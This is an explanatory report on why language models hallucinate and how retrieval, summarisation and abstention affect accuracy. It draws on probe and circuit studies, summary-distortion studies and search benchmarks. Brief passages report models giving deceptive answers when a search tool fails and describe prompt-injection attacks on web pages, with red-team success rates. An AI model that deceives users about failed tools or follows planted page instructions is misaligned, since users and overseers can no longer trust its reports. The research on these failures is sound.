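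The probes were trained on trivia questions and tested on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, a conventional probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 on the trivia questions to 0.54 on PopQA, close to chance, while the new probe's fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Across three small models and two unfamiliar datasets, the new probes scored between 0.57 and 0.74 and beat the conventional ones in five of six comparisons. The two kinds of probe also read the network at different points in the text, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. Even the best of these probes ranks a right answer above a wrong one only about three times in four, so it would let many errors through.

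According to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a simpler measure, the confidence in a model's output probabilities, detected hallucinations better than a probe in every model tested above 410 million parameters. The probe's advantage was that it could flag a question before the model began to answer. In the same study, pushing activations in the direction the probe had found did not correct the hallucinations in any of the seven models, so a detectable signal may have little influence on the answer.

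### Features for familiar names

To find out what influences a model's decision to answer, researchers have to change the activity inside the network and see whether the reply changes. In March 2025, Anthropic published such a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. It breaks the network's activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable topic or function.

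The model completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it was sorry but could find no record of him. The chat format alone activated a group of "can't answer" features, and "unknown name" features increased their activation, so declining to answer appears to be the default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

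To test this account, Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while the model processed the Batkin question, and it named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the same features for the Jordan question, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism may explain one ordinary hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several features for known people and answers were weakly active, presumably because his name was familiar, although the model could not produce one of his papers. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without intervention, and activating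 the features made it invent a paper.

The evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one model, and some of it does not fit the proposed explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

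Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in a model's activations that distinguish known from unknown entities. Pushing the activations along these directions made the model refuse questions about known entities or invent details about unknown ones. The researchers found the directions in the pretrained model, and the same directions affected the chat version, so post-training had apparently connected an existing signal to the decision to refuse.

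### The commit-or-abstain circuit

Some questions have no answer even when their subject is familiar, for instance because they rest on a false premise or the supplied document omits the relevant fact. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied such questions in ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families.

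One study examined the scores a model computes for its first token, before it has written anything. Some tokens, such as "Unsure", typically begin an abstention, and all others count as committing to an answer. The margin is the highest score among the committing tokens minus the highest among the abstaining ones. Its sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The margin was higher on average for answerable questions and separated them from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.81, so the scores do reflect the difference. However, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

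To locate the responsible components, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each MLP block, the two kinds of component in a layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing every gate first to open and then to close. The gates that resisted this pressure marked the components that mattered, typically about 5% of the total. Components that promote commitment tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention came later and often failed to reverse the decision.

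Two interventions tested these roles. Multiplying the output of the abstention components by up to three cut wrongful answers to unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%, but raised wrongful abstentions on answerable ones from 32% to 42%. Even much stronger amplification did not eliminate the wrongful answers. Amplifying the commitment components had the opposite effect, almost eliminating wrongful abstentions at ten times their normal strength.

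Removing the abstention components made models answer more often, as expected, but so did removing the commitment components. Without the commitment components, the models' margins also separated answerable from unanswerable questions less well. "Commitment-promoting" is therefore a loose name, because these components also help models tell the two kinds of question apart.

The signal is still useful. A small classifier that read the circuit's activity made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin, and reduced wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. Semantic entropy was almost useless, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. Entropy is low both when a model repeats the same unsupported answer and when it consistently answers that nobody knows.

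Claude appeared to abstain by default unless a familiar name overrode that default, whereas the ten open models first built up commitment to an answer and abstained only as a late correction. Both accounts could be right, because the studies used different models, methods and kinds of question. In both, the model has an internal signal to abstain, but it is too weak to determine the reply.

### From internal state to wording

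Even a strong signal does not automatically appear in the text. The model generates a word such as "probably" like any other token, and no step copies the probability of an answer into the sentence. Post-training may even discourage hedges. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues in which reward models often favoured replies that expressed high confidence, whether or not they were correct. That finding is more direct evidence than Naboulsi's artificial rater for the suspicion that preference training rewards confident wording.

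Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether verbal confidence tracks accuracy by having models rate each MMLU option on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" confidence. They converted the labels to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The average calibration error was about 34% before post-training and 50% after. The exact figures depend on the conversion, since few people would take "very low" to mean zero, but the error increased in all six models.

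The labels also depended on who seemed to have given the answer. The researchers showed each model identical answers, sometimes as its own earlier reply and sometimes as part of the user's message. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, confidence was on average 27 percentage points higher on the verbal scale, 18 points higher for percentages and 16 points higher for the probability of "true". The verbal-scale gap ranged from 2.5 points for the larger Llama model to 46 for the larger Qwen. Since the answers were the same, this extra confidence had nothing to do with accuracy. Developers can remove some of it without retraining by presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating.

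The experiment shows that the words a model uses to express confidence can be badly wrong even when its output probabilities are more informative. However, multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, and a confidence label that a model chooses on request may differ from a hedge it writes unprompted in the middle of a paragraph.

Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. The Brier score penalises a stated confidence c by (1 − c)² if the answer is right and by c² if it is wrong. The average penalty is lowest when stated confidence matches accuracy. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%. In the comparison of reward schemes, small models trained with rewards of this type were well calibrated.

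### Errors that look like knowledge

If a model gives the same wrong year for the bridge in all five samples, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a well-learned fact. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claims to arbitrary errors and exclude misconceptions learned from the training text. The two-sample check also misses errors that the model repeats. Post-training may cause both methods to miss more errors, because training on preferences can concentrate a model's probability on one answer and make its samples agree more often than its accuracy justifies.

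Looking inside the network does not necessarily reveal whether an answer is false. Guo and Li's theory predicts that a model short of memory will give some false statements the same score as true ones. Some features respond to familiar names, but familiarity is a poor guide when the stored fact is wrong. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up to the work on known and unknown entities, describes a model that confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering its entity features worked on this false answer too.

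A probe trained on labelled errors could in principle catch some consistent errors. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, however, the probe did worse than semantic entropy, which suggests that a large share of those models' errors were arbitrary. Filtering out the arbitrary errors leaves fewer errors, and those that remain are more consistent on average. A reader who checks one of them by asking the chatbot again will probably get the same false answer.

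## What is lost when many sources become one short reply

A reply can mislead even when the model has correct and complete documents, because the reply has to leave out most of their text. This loss is separate from the loss of facts in a model's weights. The omitted details are still in the documents, where a reader can find them. The table gives an invented example of each of six ways this happens.

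| What goes wrong | The sources | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| A qualification disappears | The bridge is open to lorries except in high winds. | The bridge is open to lorries. |
| A finding widens | A drug lowered blood pressure in 200 men over 60. | The drug lowers blood pressure. |
| Two people merge | One architect called John Reid was born in 1921. Another designed the library. | John Reid, born in 1921, designed the library. |
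| A dispute looks settled | Two historians date a letter to 1610 and a third dates it to 1640. | The letter dates from 1610. |
| An old figure looks current | A page from 2019 gives the entry fee as £8. | Entry costs £8. |
| A false premise survives | The user asks why the museum closed in 2020. It stayed open, with fewer visitors. | It closed because visitor numbers fell. |

Some of these replies would pass a simple check against the sources, because one page does give the fee as £8 and two historians do date the letter to 1610. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading material, includes a prompt that deals with part of this problem. The model must judge relevance, meaning whether a passage concerns the same entity, time and place as the question, and ignore whether the passage is correct. The 2019 page would not count as evidence about today's fee, and one architect's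 biography would not count as evidence about the other architect.

### Two steps of compression

Suppose a search for an invented sleep remedy, valerin, returns two passages. One reads: "In a four-week trial, adults over 65 who took valerin fell asleep 12 minutes sooner on average than those who took a placebo." The other reads: "A larger trial of the same length, in the same age group, found no difference." A model might shorten them in two steps:

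| Version | True conclusions now out of reach | False conclusions that now seem natural |
|---|---|---|
| "In a trial, adults over 65 who took valerin fell asleep 12 minutes sooner." | The trials disagree. Neither lasted more than four weeks. | All the evidence is favourable. |
| "Valerin helps people fall asleep faster." | Both trials were limited to people over 65. The reported gain was 12 minutes. | Trials have shown that it works for younger adults. |

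The first version accurately describes one trial, so comparing it with that passage would reveal no error, but it misleads the reader by leaving out the other trial. Lack of room is a poor excuse, since a 20-word sentence, only six words longer than the first version, can hold both qualifications and the disagreement: "One four-week trial found that valerin helped over-65s fall asleep 12 minutes sooner, but a larger one found no effect."

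### Overgeneralised summaries of research

Scientific papers are a good place to measure such losses because their authors usually choose qualifications with care. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes:

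- a result about particular participants becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events",
- a result in the past tense moves into the present,
- a description becomes a recommendation.

In one abstract, the researchers concluded that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 summarized this by describing the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses and the 26-week period and added a claim about safety.

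Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained one much more often:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude. Across all the abstracts, the summaries by three versions of Claude and by GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the originals. Newer models generally did worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5, at 41% with the plain request, did better than GPT-4 Turbo.

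Peters and Chin-Yee also examined human summaries of the 100 full articles, from a digest that experts write for doctors. These summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones. Summaries written by experts for experts are a high standard, though, and those from a university press office might have been much worse.

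The study shows that most of the models routinely widen claims, but these percentages don't measure how often the wider claims are wrong. A summary that changed "was associated" to "is associated" counted as broader, though many readers would see nothing wrong with it. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be both useful and justified, and they did not check whether the evidence warranted the ones they found. They judged summaries by fidelity to the original, which is reasonable when a user asks only for a summary.

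Readers may widen the claims further. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate 18 research conclusions in different wordings. Laypeople judged unqualified statements to be more broadly applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave higher ratings than the laypeople. A patient who reads "statins reduce cardiovascular events" probably won't supply the missing limits, as a scientist might from experience.

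### Lost hedges in newer models

Tests from 2026 show that models still make a closely related error, restating a possibility as a fact. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, one sentence at a time, and measured whether each rewrite expressed more or less certainty than the original. One report offered chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for something on a chest X-ray, and a small Qwen model's paraphrase stated it as the cause.

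Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each pair of sentences in both orders without being told which was the original. People disagree a lot about such comparisons, but the model's judgements were closer to the human average than a typical person's were. The table gives results for the largest model tested from each of three companies.

| Model | Science rewritten as news: more certain / less certain | Radiology paraphrased: more certain / less certain |
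|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% / 31% | 16% / 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% / 24% | 17% / 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% / 20% | 16% / 3% |

All three models strengthened radiology sentences more often than they weakened them. The news results varied more, and GPT-5.4 weakened claims there twice as often as it strengthened them, so overconfidence is a strong tendency here but not a universal one. Claude's results are also less reassuring than in the 2025 study, although the two studies measured different things.

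Changes in certainty can build up when a text is rewritten several times, as when a chatbot summarises a summary. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, it had raised the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five, each based on the one before. In the scientific sentences, certainty changed mostly in the first rewrite and then stayed about the same.

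Pressure for space doesn't fully explain the effect, since a paraphrase doesn't have to be shorter than the original. Belem and colleagues also compared texts of matched length and found that differences in length didn't fully account for it. In longer texts, where models could drop or merge claims, five smaller models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims they kept from academic abstracts. They raised certainty three to eleven times as often as they lowered it, although the method for matching claims in long texts has had less validation.

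Simple remedies help only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of news rewrites that changed that level fell from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so the bias disappeared, but many individual sentences were still wrong. Findings conflict on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, and they recommend it for important work. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at zero in all five models they tried, mostly toward greater certainty.

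Some qualifications disappear before a chatbot writes its reply, because search systems often have access only to a paper's abstract, which is already a summary. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model on papers from a small set of journals. In some fields, the model interpreted the main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. Abstracts may also be getting more assertive. According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. Authors' use of chatbots could explain this change, but the count alone can't prove it.

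### What happens when a model has to be brief

Developers often instruct chatbots to be concise, because short replies are quicker and cheaper. The best-known evidence that this causes errors comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests by the AI-testing company Giskard. The tests include 876 questions taken from satirical articles in English, French and Spanish. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. An example of a failed reply names Italy and describes a nonexistent confidential agreement between the French and Italian governments.

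Seventeen models each answered about half the questions with neutral instructions and the rest with an instruction to be brief, such as "answer the question briefly". A reply passed if it didn't present the satire as fact, so even "I'm not aware of that" passed. Eleven of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did significantly worse with the brief instructions. The largest drop was 20%.

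Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the result to the length of a good rebuttal, which has to identify the false premise, explain why it is false and give the correct information. That is plausible for many questions but can't be the whole explanation, because a five-word reply could pass this test. An instruction to answer briefly may also suggest to the model that an answer exists.

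The experiment used questions drawn from satire, so it does not show that brevity makes ordinary factual answers less accurate. It also left out models that reason before they answer. Giskard added some of these, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to a second version of Phare. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that they were better than other models at rejecting a false claim when a user stated it outright, but no better when the question merely assumed it. False premises were therefore still a problem in late 2025. The report gives no new figures for brevity, so its effect on newer models remains unknown.

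Other evidence favours short replies. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 test problems. When he limited large models to 50 words on mathematics and 10 on reading comprehension, their accuracy on these problems rose from 40% to about 66%. But he had selected the problems because large models did badly on them, so almost any change of instructions might have improved their accuracy somewhat. On reading comprehension, where the answer may depend on several sentences, the large models did not catch up with the small ones at all.

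Long replies also give a model more chances to be wrong. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) tested this by asking a model for biographies of different lengths and checking their individual claims. About 94.5% of the claims were correct at 100 words, and about 90.5% at 500 words. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biography contains eight to nine times as many false claims.

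These results fit together if brevity leaves less room both for invented detail and for the corrections and limits that keep a true statement from misleading. Standard accuracy scores penalize only the invented detail, so a reply that makes one supported claim and omits nine important ones scores 100%. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a bias of this sort in a common automatic score for faithfulness to sources. Prompts that asked for concise answers scored higher partly because the answers were shorter, although some of the advantage remained after correcting for length.

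### Ambiguous and contested questions

A question is ambiguous if it has different correct answers under different readings. "When was Michael Jordan born?" has the answer 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the computer scientist, and the right reply distinguishes the two. A question is contested if sources disagree about the answer under a single reading, as with the date of the letter. Answering it requires judging which sources to believe.

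Conflicts are common in retrieved documents. The system in *ConflictRAG* (2026) detected at least one conflict in about 68% of 1,000 questions that earlier researchers had collected for their ambiguity. A basic system puts all the retrieved passages into the model's input and relies on the model to resolve any conflicts. Another approach uses only the highest-ranked passage. This makes the reply consistent, but the conflict is missing from both the model's input and the reply.

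*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) sets a stricter standard with RAMDocs, a test of 500 questions paired with documents that include several valid answers, irrelevant text and misinformation. A reply counts as correct only if it gives every valid answer and none that rests on misinformation alone, so a model fails if it picks one answer or lists everything it finds.

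Reporting a disagreement can mislead if one side has no good evidence. For *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) collected Google results for a week in January 2026, including results about the "15-minute city", a planning idea in which people can reach everyday services close to home. Conspiracy theorists describe it as a plot to monitor and control residents. Most of the AI Overviews for conspiratorial searches rejected the theories, if only briefly, but 12.5% of those about 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One included the phrase "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". The researchers found this kind of framing much less often for the older and better-known theory about aircraft trails.

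A clarifying question avoids both false balance and a wrong guess about what the user meant, but it costs every user an extra turn. Suppose that a share q of users have the usual reading in mind, that an answer to the wrong reading costs a user W, and that an extra question costs A. Asking is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × W > A

If a wrong answer is five times as bad as asking a clarifying question, the system should ask when fewer than 80% of users mean the usual reading. For Michael Jordan, it can do better by giving both dates in one short sentence. A clarifying question makes more sense for Shah and Bender's patient, who wants the number of an advice nurse, because a list of every possible number would be useless. Both approaches require the system to detect the ambiguity. Clarifying questions also don't help with contested facts, since the user can't be expected to know which historian is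 right.

### The comparison with ten links

Direct answers save effort, as the eye-tracking study of answer boxes found, and condensing loses little when the question is about an opening time or a unit conversion. For harder questions, readers without a generated summary have to condense the sources themselves. Someone who skims ten results also misses dates, forgets qualifications and may stop at the first page that seems to settle the matter. The pages can be unreliable too. In the Google study, the ordinary links for conspiratorial searches included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

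Human writers also distort what they condense. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30% of scientific findings were exaggerated in the media. By their own measure, the level of certainty changed in 24% of human-written news versions of their scientific sentences, compared with 44–75% when five models rewrote the same findings as news. The comparison is rough because journalists had other aims and more context, but the models did worse than the journalists, as well as worse than the medical experts.

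A generated answer replaces the few minutes a member of the public would spend reading ten links, but neither comparison tests that kind of reading. A fair test would give some people the links and others the generated reply, then ask both groups what the evidence shows, whom it applies to, and how sure they are.

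## How retrieval supplies evidence, and where it fails

A model can condense only the pages that a search returns, so a grounded answer depends on the search software picking the right few passages from a vast collection.

### From question to prompt

Suppose a user who has been chatting about film jobs asks, "What does PGGB stand for, and can I join it as a freelancer?" A typical system first rewrites the question as search queries. A language model might produce "PGGB film industry", which draws on the earlier conversation, and "PGGB join freelancer".

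The system then looks for matching passages in two ways. Keyword search scores a passage by the query words it contains, and rare words count for more. A common weight for a word is ln(N/n), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million passages, "PGGB" might occur in 10 and get a weight of 11.5, while "join" occurs in 100,000 and gets 2.3. This makes keyword search good at finding unusual names. But if the Guild's page has the heading "Who is eligible?", the word "join" won't match it.

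Embedding search can find relevant passages that don't share the query's words. A neural network turns the query and each passage into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Software then returns the passages whose vectors best match the query's. "Join" and "eligible for membership" get similar vectors, but the vector for a rare string such as "PGGB" may carry little meaning. Many systems therefore run both keyword and embedding searches and merge the results.

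A slower model called a reranker then reads the query with each passage in the merged list, one at a time, and scores how well they fit. The system puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt, which is the text given to the model that writes the answer, along with the question and perhaps an instruction to rely on the passages and cite them.

All these scores measure how well a passage matches the query. Web search engines also consider a site's reputation, but that is a judgement of the site rather than of each sentence. A false passage that addresses the question directly can outrank a true one that mentions the subject in passing.

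### The formulation of 2020

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its name. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each into a vector. For a question x, their retriever gave each passage z a probability p(z|x), which rose with the match between the two vectors. A generator called BART, with 400 million parameters, then computed the probability of an answer y after reading the question and one passage. The system combined the two:

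p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x,z)

The sum covers the top-ranked passages, five or ten of them in training. Suppose three passages about a bridge have retrieval probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The generator gives the answer "1932" a probability of 0.9 given the first passage, 0.2 given the second and 0.1 given the third. The answer's overall probability is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.61. A second version of the system computes the sum separately for each token, so one answer can draw on several passages.

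The retrieval system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 44.5% of Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. T5, an 11-billion-parameter model working without retrieval, correctly answered 34.5%. Human judges also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues written by BART with and without retrieval, and rated the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the plain version in 7.1%. The researchers could also update the system's information by swapping in a newer index, without retraining.

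Retrieval should help because the documents are stored outside the model's weights. The 21 million passages contain 2.1 billion words. If BART could memorise 3.6 bits per parameter, the rate Morris and colleagues measured in other models, it could store about 0.7 bits per word. An index has no such limit, and it returns the exact text of a passage even if the fact it contains appears nowhere else.

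Most current systems no longer sum over passages. They put all the passages into one prompt, which lets the model combine them freely. But without an explicit weight p(z|x) for each passage, the model has to determine how much each one should count.

### Systems that choose their own searches

Lewis and colleagues' system searched once for every question. OpenAI distinguished that kind of quick lookup from agentic search in an earlier version of its developer guide. In agentic search, a reasoning model searches, analyses the results and decides whether to continue. The current guide lists three actions that a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra can take: search the web, open a page, and look for text within a page. For the PGGB question, the model might find the Guild's site, open the membership page, look for "freelance" and search again if the word isn't there.

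The model also chooses whether to search, and developers can influence that choice. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) instructed five commercial models to search only when the user wanted current information or when the question concerned obscure facts the model lacked. The second condition requires a model to recognise gaps in its own knowledge, and its internal signal for those is unreliable.

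### The same model with search on and off

Retrieval improves accuracy most on short factual questions. Without web access, GPT-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model answers 95.1% correctly with web search. That is close to the highest possible score, because about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong.

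For longer answers, OpenAI had o3 list the claims in each reply and check them with a browser. OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* show the share of false claims. The table shows how that share changed when OpenAI turned browsing on.

| Model | Broad concepts | People, places and other specifics | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
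| GPT-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Biographies improved most, which fits the theory, because they are full of dates and other details that can't be predicted from a rule. But the prompts in this test are easier than real ones. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were wrong even with browsing on.

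Models that answer fewer questions correctly without search gain more from it. In August 2026, Braintrust (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI, tested four models on 1,329 questions about current events. Their accuracy ranged from 2.8% to 50.7% without search and from 79.2% to 84.8% with it. This is a vendor's own test, but such a large gap is unsurprising because a model's training text may not cover these events.

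*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) found the same pattern for entries in the shipping industry's list of dangerous goods. Search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 32.2% to 81.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 5.6 points, and search multiplied its cost by 538.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because older tests had become too easy for models with search. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge then looks up each source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.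 For programming, the judge marks a whole reply as a failure if it contains an invented package or function.

The table gives hallucination rates with search off and on for two models that have since been superseded.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
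| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average but didn't help GPT-5.2 with law or Claude with programming. On research papers, it cut invented references from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. But even with search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Claude's had content that the judge could not find in the cited source. One reply correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said its questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

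OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a much lower hallucination rate for the same GPT-5.2 model, below 1% in five areas, including law and finance, when browsing was on. Much of the gap comes from what each test counts. OpenAI looked for factual errors in replies to typical ChatGPT prompts, while Fan and colleagues chose subjects full of obscure detail and also counted true claims as hallucinations if the cited source did not support them. Their judge can also make mistakes, and agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of content decisions in a check of about 120 claims. HalluHard is therefore a good guide to how far a citation can be trusted on a difficult subject, but not to how often an ordinary answer is false.

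### When the right page is missing

Retrieval can't help if the model doesn't search. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and papers and about real but little-known ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess about the obscure ones, perhaps because the training text contained a little about the obscure ones. The same slight familiarity could lead a model to skip a search it needs, although this test measured abstention, not searching.

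A model that does search may keep repeating a mistaken query in different words. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) tested GPT-5 and a Qwen model on questions about books. Telling the models not to repeat equivalent queries hardly changed the share of consecutive searches that were equivalent. If the first query has the wrong name for a book, a reworded version will probably miss the relevant page too.

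Lewis and colleagues measured how often their early system answered Natural Questions items correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. It was right 11.8% of the time and, because it could not abstain, wrong the rest of the time. Under a scoring rule that gives one point for a correct answer and deducts one for an error, those answers would average −0.76 points, while abstaining would have scored zero.

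To test what models do when search fails, OpenAI gave them questions that required browsing and made the browsing tool return errors. In the GPT-5 card, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and GPT-5-thinking 11%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5-thinking on tasks with broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In a similar test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra to mention that search was unavailable.

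These results are encouraging about outright failure, but ten plausible pages about the wrong organisation are harder to recognise as a failure than an error message is.

### Wrong, outdated and planted pages

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) includes an example of an out-of-date answer. A user asked about the biggest signing of baseball's 2025–26 offseason. GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto, who had signed with the New York Mets the previous offseason, while GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker's move to the Los Angeles Dodgers. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in answers that use the web and acknowledges that earlier models could lean too heavily on web results. An article about Soto's record contract closely matches "biggest signing" regardless of its date, but the example doesn't show whether the old answer came from such an article or from the model's weights.

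Some pages appear in the results because their owners wrote them for AI systems, which is called generative engine optimisation. These systems retrieve passages, so an owner can put a likely question in a heading and a short, self-contained answer underneath, which will closely match the query in both words and meaning. This is honest when the Production Guild does it for "Who can join?", but a shop that sells valerin, the invented sleep remedy, can do the same for "Does valerin work?" The model then receives the shop's passage without the prices and "buy now" buttons that would make a human reader wary.

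A cruder method is prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions addressed to the model. Models have become much better at ignoring such instructions. In OpenAI's own tests, resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra, compared with 27.0% for Sol. These attacks tried to trigger harmful actions such as data theft, so the results don't measure how often injection produces false answers. Resistance to injection also doesn't help when a page simply states something false, because the page contains no instructions to ignore.

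Developers can avoid many bad pages by restricting the search. OpenAI's tool accepts a list of up to 100 permitted sites. In the guide's example, a question about a diabetes drug, the list contains only medical databases and health agencies. This works well where a few institutions hold most of the reliable information, but for the PGGB question the same list would exclude the Guild's own website.

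### When the passages fall short

Suppose the search returns a page on which the Guild invites "people working in production" to apply. The page is relevant, current and correct, but it doesn't settle whether a freelancer can join. *Sufficient Context* (2024) identifies such cases by using a language model to judge whether the documents are enough to infer the answer. It also sorts the replies into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Researchers can then distinguish a model that misread good evidence from one that guessed because the evidence was missing.

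A model can answer correctly even when the documents are insufficient, by luck or because it learned the answer in training. Lewis and colleagues' system did so in 11.8% of such cases. A system that refuses whenever the documents fall short would lose those answers. The loss is small for a weak model but larger for current models, which have learned far more than BART, the model Lewis and colleagues used.

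*RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models refuse at the right time. Its short-answer version starts from 100 questions that every leading model in the study could answer from the original passages. The researchers then altered the material so that refusing was often the right response. Because the models had answered the original questions, a failure on an altered item is unlikely to be due to the question's difficulty. A second version, with 1,506 items, uses several documents at a time. To score, a model must choose the correct reason for refusing, and the test counts both missed and unnecessary refusals, so a model can't do well by refusing everything, as it could on the test with invented species names.

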